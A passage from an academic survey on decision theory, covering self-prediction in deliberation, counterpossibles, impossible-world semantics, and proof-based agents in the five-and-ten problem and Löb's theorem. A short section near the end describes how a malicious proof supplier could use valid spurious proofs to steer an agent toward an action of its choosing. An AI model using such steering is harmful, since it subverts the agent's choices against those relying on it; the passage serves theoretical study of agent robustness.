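Levi won't accept that principles of choice are always idle in this way, so he gives up credences about options. Rabinowicz objects to the step from line 2 to line 3. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he wouldn't accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to buy the bet along with taking the ten, but not on its own. Levi replies that an agent in control of both can't have such doubts, and that someone who considers the bet on its own isn't deliberating about the act.

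This reply does not answer Hájek's objection that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, and that it deliberates to find out. Levi's agent already prefers the ten, but the program with the two bills has that preference only after its loop has finished, when all that remains is to return the answer. Hájek remarks that if a perfectly rational agent saw the best option at once, its rationality would crowd out deliberation. While the loop is running, the agent is logically uncertain about what it will output, even if it is sure that it will output the best option.

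### Having a forecast without using it

By 2007 Levi allowed that an agent could coherently have credences about its options, but he called them useless for deliberation. Spohn had argued for much the same conclusion, on the grounds that a decision maker chooses the act he likes most, however probable it is, and that a model of decision should contain only what is reflected in his choices and preferences. Rabinowicz disagrees that the probabilities are useless. An agent can use them to decide which options to think about, since an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject deserves little thought. This is a sensible way to save time, but the forecast can also distort how the agent values its options, because an option that gets little thought may stay underrated.

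Hájek finds it odd that onlookers may estimate what a person will do but she may not, even though she knows more about herself than they do. She remembers her past choices, and may notice a slight inclination towards the red wine. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that deliberation gives her a different way of finding out. (The title plays on DARC, Hájek's acronym for the strong thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They start from what philosophers call transparency. A man who wants to know whether he believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not his own mind. Likewise, a guest at a bed and breakfast who wants to know whether he will have toast considers the toast. The proprietor is therefore asking him the same question whether she asks if he will have toast today or if he expects to order it.

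Liu and Price grant that this depends on what one means by "agent" and "credence". A phone in the guest's pocket might predict his order while he is still deciding, and they do not object to counting the man and the phone together as an agent with a credence about toast. Similarly, a program can have a forecasting subroutine, and whether we call its result the agent's credence is a matter of labels. Equal treatment depends on whether the loop that values the options uses the forecast.

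James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, would let an agent predict its own choice but restrict how it uses the prediction. As Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, so on his account deliberating agents have such beliefs all the time. But he calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and holds that a deliberating agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about what to call a belief.

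An agent can predict its own choice without changing how it values its options. For example, a woman is 90% sure that she will go home by train rather than by bus. The train takes 20 minutes, or 50 if there is a signal fault, and she thinks a fault is 50% likely whichever way she travels. The bus always takes 40 minutes.

| | Signal fault | No signal fault |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 45% (50 minutes) | 45% (20 minutes) |
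| Bus | 5% (40 minutes) | 5% (40 minutes) |

To value the train by conditional probability, she averages over the top row and divides by the row's total probability: (0.45 × 50 + 0.45 × 20) / 0.9 = 35 minutes. The bus comes to 40. If she were only 10% sure of taking the train, the probabilities in the top row and their total would all be a ninth as large, so the answer would still be 35. Her forecast of how long she will take to get home would rise from 35.5 minutes to 39.5, because it averages over both options. The calculation fails only if she is certain which option she will take. If she is certain to take the train, the bus's probabilities are all zero, and valuing the bus would mean dividing by zero.

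CDT gives the same values here, because the chance of a fault is 50% however likely she is to take the train. In Death in Damascus, the woman's forecast does change the values under CDT, because it changes her belief about where Death will be.

Because of the same connections, the strong thesis also rules out credences about things other than the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about where he will go, he may not have one about whether she will worry. Levi accepts a more drastic consequence for Newcomb's problem. If 99% of the predictor's forecasts of each kind are right, and the agent thinks it 50% likely that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the laws of probability give the agent a 50% credence that it will take one box. The strong thesis forbids that credence, so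 Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, on these terms, isn't a proper decision problem. An agent that can leave its forecast out of the values it assigns to its options avoids these consequences.

### Players who know their own strategies

Game theorists often allow a player to know what she will do. They commonly assume that all the players are rational and that everyone knows this. As Rabinowicz points out, each player then knows that she herself is rational, and if she can work out which strategies are rational, she knows that she won't use the others. She still has to compare her strategy with the ones she knows she won't use. Rabinowicz thinks, however, that many results need only the weaker assumption that each player believes everyone *else* to be rational.

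The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the comparison works. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a player knows that she will cooperate and believes that the other player will too. She cooperates in every situation she considers possible, so none of them includes her defecting. The theorist keeps the other player's choice fixed and looks up her payoff for defecting, which is 5. Cooperating gives her only 3, so it isn't rational. If neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The method satisfies invariance, because the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5 whether or not she will defect. But it works only because the theorist has supplied a table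 with a payoff for every combination of choices and has assumed that the other player wouldn't react.

Bonanno explains how a player could have such values using nothing more elaborate than the material conditional. In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The tap on the right is marked "c", which Bob takes to mean "cold", though it stands for *caldo*, "hot". Before choosing, Bob considers it possible that he will turn on either tap. He believes the indicative conditional "if I turn on the right tap, I will get cold water". Reading it as a material conditional is harmless because he considers some situations possible in which he turns on the right tap, and the water is cold in all of them.

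Once Bob has decided on the left tap, he rules out the situations in which he turns on the right one. He then believes "if I turn on the right tap, I will get hot water", read as a material conditional, simply because he believes he won't turn it on. Bonanno therefore has Bob use the subjunctive, "if I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water", and counts it as true exactly if Bob believed the indicative version before he decided.

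This lets a player who knows her own strategy treat all her options alike, provided that she evaluated them while they were all open. A program that proves its output too early never has a stage at which all its options are open. Bonanno also relies on a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of act and environment, and an agent inside its own environment lacks such a function.

He also requires the agent to hold the same beliefs about the environment whichever act it considers. This excludes the belief "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate, and if I defect, my opponent will defect." The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop that restriction. Their players are *translucent*: a player may believe that if she switched to another strategy, the others would switch too, perhaps because her face would reveal the switch. For each player and each alternative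 strategy, their model specifies what would happen if she switched, including any change in the other players' strategies.

Cooperation can then be rational. Suppose a player intends to cooperate, expects the other player to cooperate, and thinks that if she changed her mind, the other player would have a 75% chance of noticing and defecting too. Defecting is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, and cooperating is worth 3. But if she had intended to defect all along and still expected the other player to cooperate, there would be no change of mind to notice, so defecting would be worth 5.

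Defection is therefore worth 2 as a deviation and 5 as a plan, which violates invariance. One can restore invariance by treating defecting as planned and abandoning a plan to cooperate as two acts with separate payoffs. This is reasonable, since the other player may respond differently to them. But the player must still decide which plan to form, and for that she has to know whether the other player could detect a settled plan to defect as easily as a change of mind.

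## Conditionals with impossible antecedents

A claim about what a player would get if she defected is a counterfactual. On the standard theory, published by Stalnaker in 1968 and in a different version by Lewis in 1973, whether a counterfactual is true depends on the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is close to ours if it resembles ours in the respects that matter to the conversation. Suppose a commuter says, "If I had missed the train, I would have been late." To check this, we consider worlds where the commuter misses the train but the timetable and the distance to the office are the same. Worlds where a friend with a helicopter gets the commuter to work on time are further away, so they don't make the conditional false.

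### How the counterfactual collapses

If the commuter did miss the train, the closest world where the antecedent holds is the actual world, because the actual world resembles itself more than any other world does. Philosophers call this principle *centering*. It makes a counterfactual with a true antecedent true exactly when its consequent is true. An impossible antecedent, however, holds in no possible world, so no world can be a counterexample. This leads to vacuism, the view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true.

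Most counterfactuals in daily life fall between these extremes, because their antecedents are false but could have been true. With the output of an algorithm there is nothing in between. "A() = 5" is either true, in which case it could not have been false, or impossible. The counterfactual "if A() were 5, C would be so" therefore has only these truth values:

| | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
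| A() is 5 | true | false |
| A() is not 5 | true | true |

This is the truth table of the material conditional. The philosopher Samuel Elgin (2020), in *Counterfactual Logic and the Necessity of Mathematics*, derives the same result for pure mathematics without mentioning worlds. His target is Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018), in *The Necessity of Mathematics*, who draw on the counterfactuals that mathematicians use in their proofs. They adopt the rule that if some assumptions together with A prove B, then those assumptions alone prove "if A were so, B would be so". The collapse takes four steps:

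1. "A implies B", read as a material conditional, together with A proves B.
2. By the rule, "A implies B" alone proves "if A were so, B would be so".
3. Conversely, "if A were so, B would be so" together with A proves B.
4. So the counterfactual proves "A implies B", and the two are equivalent.

In the five-and-ten problem, "A() = 5" and "U() = 5" are statements of arithmetic, so the derivation applies to them directly. Elgin takes the collapse as a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. A true material conditional stays true when something is added to its antecedent, but a true counterfactual usually doesn't. For example, a match that would light if struck would not light if soaked and then struck.

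(A counterfactual about the physical act escapes the collapse, since a small miracle inside the machine could make it hand over the other bill without disturbing arithmetic.)

### What the collapse does to expected value

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it will take the five and 10% sure that it will take the ten, and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. After the collapse, "if I took the ten, I would get $1,000" is true if the agent takes the five and false if it takes the ten, so the agent's credence in it should be 0.9. "If I took the ten, I would get $10" is true in both cases, so the agent's credence in it should be 1. The two credences sum to 1.9, but they should sum to at most 1 because nobody can end up with both exactly $10 and exactly $1,000.

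Gibbard and Harper's formula multiplies each such credence by the value of the result. For four possible results, it gives the following.

| Result | Credence in "if I took the five, I would get this" | Credence in "if I took the ten, I would get this" |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of credences | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Sum of credence × dollars | 106 | 914.5 |

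The figures in the bottom row are not expected values, because an average needs weights that sum to 1. They depend on which results are listed. Adding $1,000,000 to the list would raise the figure for the ten by $900,000, although the agent is certain that neither bill will bring it that much.

Dividing each figure by the sum of its credences doesn't fix the method. The five is then worth about $82 and the ten about $247, so the method favours the better bill. But if the agent is 90% sure that it will take the ten, the five is worth about $247 and the ten $85. The method favours whichever bill the agent expects to leave, so it violates invariance even though it applies one rule to both bills.

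A counterpossible is vacuously true even if the agent does not know its own output and so does not know that the antecedent is impossible. An agent that is 90% sure the antecedent is impossible must therefore be at least 90% sure that the conditional is true.

The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* shows that a similar distortion can affect possible options. A man would enjoy a walk if it were dry, but it is pouring, and he thinks there is only a 1 in 5 chance that he will go. A dry walk is worth 5 to him, a wet one −5, and staying in at most 1. Instead of describing the dry state as "it is dry", he describes it as "it is dry, or I walk if and only if I don't actually walk". The added clause is false whatever he actually does, so both descriptions fit the same cases. But if he is in fact going to stay in, the clause would be true if he walked. His credence that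 the "dry" state would hold if he walked is therefore at least 4/5, so the walk's value under the formula is at least 3, and he goes out in the rain.

He can fix this by leaving the word "actually" out of his descriptions, but that won't help the agent with the two bills, because its problem comes from the antecedent.

### The case for vacuism

Giving up vacuism would prevent the collapse. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that this would be a mistake.

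One argument starts from the idea that a counterfactual concerns only what happens where its antecedent holds. Impossible antecedents all hold in the same possible worlds, namely none, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. Since "if A were so, A would be so" is surely true even when A is impossible, they are all true. A second argument does not use possible worlds. If A could not hold without C, then C would hold if A did. An impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without C, whatever C is, and the conditional is true.

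Williamson, like Schwarz, appeals to the proof that there is no largest prime. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, plus 1) would be prime, since dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. It would also not be prime, since it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both counterfactuals and conclude that no such p exists. If impossible suppositions blocked ordinary deductions, the proof would fail when stated in counterfactuals, and nobody thinks it does.

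Williamson adds an argument about names. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, because both names refer to Venus and the counterfactual is about the planet, whatever anyone calls it. But those who reject vacuism usually want to say that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would still be Hesperus and would not be Phosphorus. They then have to explain why swapping the names preserves truth in the first conditional but not in the second.

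Williamson holds that all counterpossibles are true, and he attributes the apparent falsity of some to a rule of thumb. Someone who has accepted "if A were so, C would be so" automatically rejects "if A were so, C would not be so". The rule is reliable when A is possible. When A is impossible, however, both conditionals are true on his view, and people accept whichever they reach first and reject the other. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false because we remember that consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. Equally good deductions show that 290 would be divisible by 3, but they are longer. He compares "every unicorn is hornless", which also sounds false, although logicians count it as true because there are no unicorns to be exceptions.

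On this view, an agent may find "if I took the five, I would get $5" more convincing than "if I took the five, I would get $1,000" only because it reached the first conclusion sooner. If a procedure stopped at the first answer it found, its choice would depend on the order of its search.

Counterpossibles can still be useful if vacuism is true. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on Williamson's view, but it could not have shortened the proof of the theorem, because using it there would require a reason to believe it that does not assume the theorem. A vacuist could therefore tell the agent to rely only on conditionals that it can support without using the falsity of their antecedents. The agent can support "if I took the five, I would get $5" in this way from the text of U(). This advice is sensible, but the agent would then be ranking its options by the support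 for each conditional rather than its truth, and vacuism includes no account of which support counts.

In the survey *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek finds gaps in the rule-of-thumb explanation. Many philosophers judge some counterpossibles false while aware that the antecedent is impossible, yet they have no trouble with empty generalizations such as the one about unicorns. The survey also describes Matthias Jenny's argument from the theory of computation. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts, or, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is valid. But a method for the halting problem would yield a method for the logical one, and Jenny argues that computer scientists who study such relations are studying counterpossibles, some true and some false. *The counterpossibles of science* replies that computer scientists'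 understanding is better explained by a rule of thumb, by which people reason from the antecedent to the consequent and ignore that the antecedent is impossible.

Experiments have not decided the matter. *Counterpossibles in Science* (2023) presented 86 biologists with two counterfactuals about a well-known biological model, both with antecedents that many philosophers would call impossible. The biologists consistently judged one true and the other false. This is good evidence about how scientists reason, but Williamson's rule of thumb also predicts that people will make such distinctions.

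Kocurek reports a compromise from the philosopher Barbara Vetter, who accepts vacuism except for counterfactuals about what one's evidence supports. Suppose a detective knows that either Jones or Smith is guilty and then learns that it was Jones. She can truly say, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith," to explain why she questioned them both, even if Smith was abroad and could not have done it. The evidence of an agent that has not finished its computation doesn't rule out either bill, so the agent could evaluate both in this way. But such conditionals, like EDT's conditional probabilities, also give information about whatever is correlated with the choice.

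Vacuism may well be right about the English word "if". A programmer is still free to give the agent a different conditional.

### Adding impossible worlds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, an impossible world is often defined as a way things could not have been. In *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach*, Daniel Nolan (1997) proposes that every statement that cannot be true is true in some impossible world. We can then evaluate a counterpossible by checking whether its consequent holds in the closest world, possible or not, where its antecedent holds. In one impossible world every statement is true, but that world is so unlike ours that it hardly ever matters. Suppose that one electron in a distant galaxy both had and lacked a negative charge. By classical logic, it follows that all Australians vote for the Greens. Nolan thinks that they would not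 all do so, because nobody in Australia would know about the electron.

To evaluate an option it will not choose, an agent must limit what it deduces from the supposition that it chooses that option. Supposing that A() = 5, the agent can run through the code of U() and get 5, but it can also run through the code of A() and get 10, which contradicts the supposition. It needs a world where U() runs as usual and A() does not. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than its real output, and how that would affect other algorithms. They are not sure the question is meaningful. Nolan expects ordinary inferences to mostly hold in nearby impossible worlds. For example, from "if I proved that π is a fraction, I would become rich", we can safely infer "if I proved that π is a fraction, I would own more than five dollars". He offers this as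 reasonable inference rather than a formal rule, and doubts that many formal rules hold for all impossible suppositions.

The impossible world that most resembles the actual one can also be one that breaks the link between the agent's action and its payoff. Suppose the agent in fact takes the $10 bill, so that A() = 10 and U() = 10, and compare two impossible worlds where A() = 5. In one, U() = 5, so two outputs differ from the actual ones, but the agent still receives the bill it takes. In the other, U() = 10, so only one output differs, but the agent receives $10 for taking the $5 bill.

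Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, whose theory Williamson criticizes, measure a world's closeness first by how many of its sentences conflict with the background facts. Suppose the agent takes the ten and the background facts are just the two outputs. Then the world where it takes the five and U() is still 10 is closer than the one where it takes the five and U() is 5, so the five is worth $10. If the agent does take the five, the actual world is the closest one (this is called centering), so the five is worth $5, half as much as when the agent leaves it. We can avoid this by adding "the agent receives the bill it takes" to the background facts and giving it enough weight, but then we decide what the five is worth before we consult the ranking.

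Closest-world semantics with impossible worlds is a uniform method, but it satisfies invariance only under a suitable ranking of worlds. Centering fixes the value of the chosen option, so the ranking must give each unchosen option the value that centering would give it if the agent chose it.

### Any possible world before any impossible one

Nolan was tempted to add what he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which every possible world, however odd, is closer to ours than any impossible one. The condition explains why people don't consider contradictory kangaroos or electrons when they discuss ordinary possibilities. Under this condition, if an antecedent is possible, the closest worlds where it holds are all possible, so every necessary truth holds in them.

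The condition doesn't settle what an unchosen option is worth. If "A() = 5" is impossible, it holds only in impossible worlds, and the condition doesn't determine which of those is closest. Huang and Wen, who build a version of the condition into their logic, also distinguish impossible worlds that obey classical logic but violate a necessary truth, such as the atomic number of gold, from those where logic itself fails. If "A() = 5" is true in worlds of the first kind, the agent can still use logic to work out the payoff. But some axiom of arithmetic has to fail in those worlds, since the axioms together imply that A() = 10. Their stronger system ensures that there is always some world in which to evaluate a counterpossible, so it isn't automatically true, but whoever builds the model decides which axiom fails there.

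The condition does affect which suppositions lead to impossible worlds. Kocurek cites an example from David Vander Laan in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional "if this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false, since the message would be a sign that arithmetic was inconsistent. But the computer could malfunction, so the antecedent is possible, and the consistency of arithmetic, if it holds, is a necessary truth. The condition therefore makes the conditional true. Those who hear it as false are keeping the program in working order and letting arithmetic change, so they treat an impossible world as closer than a world with a faulty computer.

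We face the same choice when we ask what would follow if the agent's algorithm returned 5. "The program in this machine returns 5" is possible, because the owner could have installed another program. Under the condition, we must therefore consider a world where the machine runs another program, even if we meant to ask about the actual program. FDT, on one reading of "my algorithm", keeps the program fixed and changes its output, and Kocurek notes that this violates the condition. To keep both the condition and the intended question, we have to specify in the antecedent which program the machine runs, which makes the antecedent impossible.

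Nolan himself doubted that people always respect the condition. He suggests it might be natural to say that if all the experts adopted a rival logic and it led to great advances in technology, the rival logic would turn out to be correct. Yet the rival logic is incorrect in every possible world where this happens.

### Setting a mathematical fact by hand

An alternative to ranking worlds is to treat a mathematical fact as if it could be changed. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How mathematics can make a difference*, study explanations in which a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one. They describe evaluating a counterfactual as "holding fixed" some facts, "twiddling" another, and "ramifying", or following up the consequences. They model this with structural equations, which causal models use to specify how each variable depends on others.

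Such a model of the two bills needs one variable for A(), one for U(), and the equation U() = A(). To evaluate taking the five, we delete whatever normally determines A(), set A() to 5, and compute U(), which gives 5. The same steps for the ten give 10. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, we add a variable for the prediction that also depends on A(), so setting A() changes both the choice and the prediction.

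This method comes closer than the others in this section to satisfying invariance by design. The agent deletes the source of its output and sets the output directly, even for the option it will choose. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on which option it will choose, as long as the equations don't. The method also agrees with centering, because setting A() to its actual value gives the actual payoff if the equations are correct.

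The equations are hard to get. In arithmetic, U() is just the number 10, and nothing marks it as depending on A(). A programmer could draw a model with no link between them, in which both bills would be worth $10. Experiments can show which variables causally depend on which, but no experiment can make the same program return a different output on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the problem is smaller than it looks, because their agents need only answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change, and people manage such reasoning with rough heuristics. Kocurek doubts that any single model fits every case and suggests that artificial agents could learn which models earn them the most in typical situations. He admits that an account of how an agent ought to assess such dependencies would be more satisfying.

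### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek's own approach, which he developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, does not require impossible facts. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 so that Pluto no longer counted as one. Someone explaining the decision might say, "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets." This is true as an explanation, and Kocurek thinks we understand it by changing what "planet" means while keeping the facts about the objects the same. On another reading it is false, because making Pluto bigger would not change the other objects.

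An agent could understand "if A() were 5" similarly, by finding an interpretation of its symbols that makes "A() = 5" true and checking what else is true under it. For instance, it could let "A" stand for a function that returns 5. The text of U() contains the symbol "A", so under this interpretation it describes a universe that returns 5. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent lets "A" stand for a function that returns 10. If it makes such a substitution for every option, including the one it will choose, the values satisfy invariance.

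They satisfy it only if "A" also changes its meaning inside the universe program U(). If the agent reinterprets "A" in the antecedent but not in U(), the five is worth $10 again. Kocurek accepts that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" for this reason. He and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, shifting interpretations and adding impossible worlds produce the same logic. One advantage of his approach is that people can often work out what a sentence would mean under another definition, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could find out which impossible world is closest.

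### Probabilities on an impossible supposition

To compute an option's expected value, the agent also needs probabilities on the supposition that it takes the option. Schwarz doubts that these probabilities exist when the supposition is impossible. An agent that supposes its algorithm A() returns 5 should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, since it could not work out anything if it no longer knew whether 0 = 1. But the axioms of arithmetic imply that A() returns 10, and by the laws of probability, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. So "A() = 10" should have probability 1, and so should "A() = 5", because the agent has supposed it. The same laws rule this out, since the two statements exclude each other and their probabilities can therefore sum to at most 1.

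Williamson raises the same problem for supposing any contradiction. The contradiction should have probability 1 on the supposition that it is true, but the axioms give it 0. He thinks changing the axioms to suit counterpossibles would lose the mathematical strength that makes probability theory useful.

Kocurek answers that the axioms can stay as they are if we distinguish the agent's logical words from the theorist's. When a theorist writes that the probability of "not X" is 1 minus the probability of X, the "not" is the theorist's and obeys classical logic. The agent's "not" may behave differently under a strange supposition. Suppose the agent imagines worlds where it would accept both "A() = 5" and "A() is not 5". The theorist can assign a total probability of 1 to the worlds where "A() = 5" is true and 0 to the worlds where it isn't. The agent's sentence "A() is not 5" can also have probability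 1, because it can be true in the same worlds, and the probabilities of the worlds still sum to 1.

This answers the objection that such probabilities must be incoherent, but it does not guarantee an expected value. Suppose that, conditional on taking the five, the agent assigns 80% probability to worlds where it gets only $5 and 20% to worlds where "I get $5" and "I get $1,000" are both true. The probabilities of the worlds sum to 1, but "I get $5" has probability 1 and "I get $1,000" has probability 0.2. If the agent weights the payoffs by these figures, it values the five at $205. To form a proper average, it has to assign a single value to each world, including those where it gets both amounts, or consider only impossible worlds in which every option has exactly one payoff.

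## Evaluating options by proof: the five-and-ten problem and the chicken rule

A procedure could avoid both impossible worlds and probabilities by relying only on what it can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can prove from the text of U() alone that if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. An agent that finds these two proofs takes the ten. But the "if" in them is the material conditional, so there may be other proofs about the same bills, and which ones exist can depend on which bill the agent takes.

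### Searching from the best outcome down

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version that takes as input the text of the agent's program, A(), and of the program that produces the outcome, U().

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each option a:
        if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then U() = o":
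            return a
return the first option on the list
```

The test on the third line covers proofs of every length. No ordinary program can carry it out, because a search that has found nothing so far may still succeed later. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give the algorithm an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement has a proof. This is acceptable because they offer the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best option, not as practical software.

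Suppose an agent that uses this algorithm plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it alone cooperates. The search goes as follows:

1. Does cooperating provably lead to 3? No, because a player who cooperates never gets 3.
2. Does defecting provably lead to 3? No, because the copy would defect too, and the outcome would be 1.
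3. Does cooperating provably lead to 2? Yes, because the copy would cooperate too. The algorithm returns "cooperate".

The proof in line 3 already uses the fact that both players run the same program, so no one has to specify separately that the opponent is a copy. But the method requires the choice to determine the outcome. If the payoff depends on a coin toss, no option provably leads to any particular outcome, and the algorithm defaults to the first option on its list.

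### A program that always outputs Low

The answers in lines 1 and 2 are correct only if Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids the option in question. It often can prove this when the algorithm analyses some other program. This caused the earlier error with the program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably avoids High and Med, both provably lead to 3.

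The order of the options then determines the recommendation. If Med is first on the list, the algorithm recommends Med after a single question, without using the rule that Med pays 2. If High is first, the algorithm recommends High, which is the right answer, but the proof is no better, and the algorithm would still recommend High if High paid nothing. If Low is first, the algorithm finds no proof that Low leads to 3, so it recommends the next option.

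A *spurious counterfactual* is a conditional like "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3", provable only because the program provably doesn't take the option. An outside observer can screen such conditionals out. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, an option "leads to" an outcome only if the conditional is provable and it is not provable that the program avoids the option. For the program that always outputs Low, this test gives Low the value 1 and gives High and Med no value. Having no value is better than having a wrong one, but a procedure can't choose by comparing options that have no values.

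### The proof that makes an agent take the five

An agent that reasons about itself faces a subtler danger, because what it proves affects what it does. In the program that Demski and Garrabrant analyse, the agent searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

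The agent takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. This is surprising, because that conditional seems safe to assert of any statement. But Peano arithmetic can't prove it for every statement. If P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to saying that arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which means that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel had shown that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

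Now let P be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search, if it is long enough, finds a proof that values the five above the ten, since P values them at 5 and 0.
3. So the agent takes the five, and A() = 5.
4. By the text of the universe program, U() = 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
5. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P is therefore true as a material conditional.
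6. So if P is provable, P is true. Lines 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
8. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the five.

The proof doesn't use the line of U() that pays $10 for the ten, so it would be just as good if the ten paid a million dollars. The agent also believes nothing false. It takes the five, so "If A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true as a material conditional. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent therefore can't correct itself by thinking longer.

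Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but this agent's search eventually stops, so analyzing it requires a bounded version of the theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the bounded version to DupocBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if a search of limited length finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. When two copies play each other and the limit is high enough, each search succeeds and both copies cooperate. A self-fulfilling proof can therefore lead to good or bad outcomes, depending on what the program does when it finds one.

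A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that an adversary could use such proofs to steer an agent towards an action the adversary has chosen. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, gives an example. The agent gets its proofs from a separate program and checks each one. If a proof shows that one action brings a certain payoff and that the others bring no more, the agent takes that action. A malicious supplier searches only for a proof that taking the five is best. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Because the proof is valid, checking it does not protect the agent, which takes the five.

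Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and otherwise takes the ten. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the bills lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill came out better. When the universe program is this simple, the fairer agent takes the ten, because the proofs that read the payoffs off the program's text are very short. But suppose that the program runs a long calculation before it pays out $10. A proof that derives the ten's payoff from the program now has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about as short as before. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might make the correct choice, the five, because of the spurious proof.

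### When an agent can safely analyse itself

The algorithm that works down from the best outcome fails on the program that always outputs Low, but it doesn't fail on itself. Soares and Fallenstein explain why, drawing on a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take a certain option, it also proves that this option leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. The search begins with the best outcome, so it returns an option that provably leads to that outcome. It can't return the option that the agent provably doesn't take, or arithmetic would have proved something false. So it returns another option, and that option really does lead to the best outcome. If arithmetic doesn't rule out any option, no spurious proofs of this kind exist.

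The agent therefore gets the best outcome that any option provably leads to, but it may still give the other options absurd values. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that the ten is first on its list. The agent first checks whether the ten provably leads to $10, finds that it does, and takes it. Arithmetic can prove how this short search ends, so it also proves that the agent doesn't take the five, and hence that the five leads to $10, to $5 and to $0. If the five is first on the list, arithmetic can't prove that the agent leaves it, since such a proof would make the agent take it. So whether the five has a single provable value depends on the order of the list. The agent chooses correctly in both cases, because the search stops before a spurious value for the five can affect the choice.

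In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out what happens when the search starts somewhere else. For each option, his agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that the option provably leads to. It then takes the option with the highest stored payoff. The agent knows the order of each list, and arithmetic proofs about the agent can use that order.

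For each option, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If a false payoff is provable, it contradicts the true one, which is also provable, and this proves that the agent doesn't take the option. Every payoff for that option is then provable, so the agent stores the first on the list.

Suppose the agent tries $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten. If the agent provably doesn't take the ten, then it stores $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, so it doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, the agent provably doesn't take the ten. If the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and the agent takes the ten in a tie, Benson-Tilsen's general theorem gives the following results for the two bills.

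| Payoff tried first for the five | Payoff tried first for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10 | $0 | the five |
| $0 | $0 | the ten |
| any | $5 or $10 | the ten |

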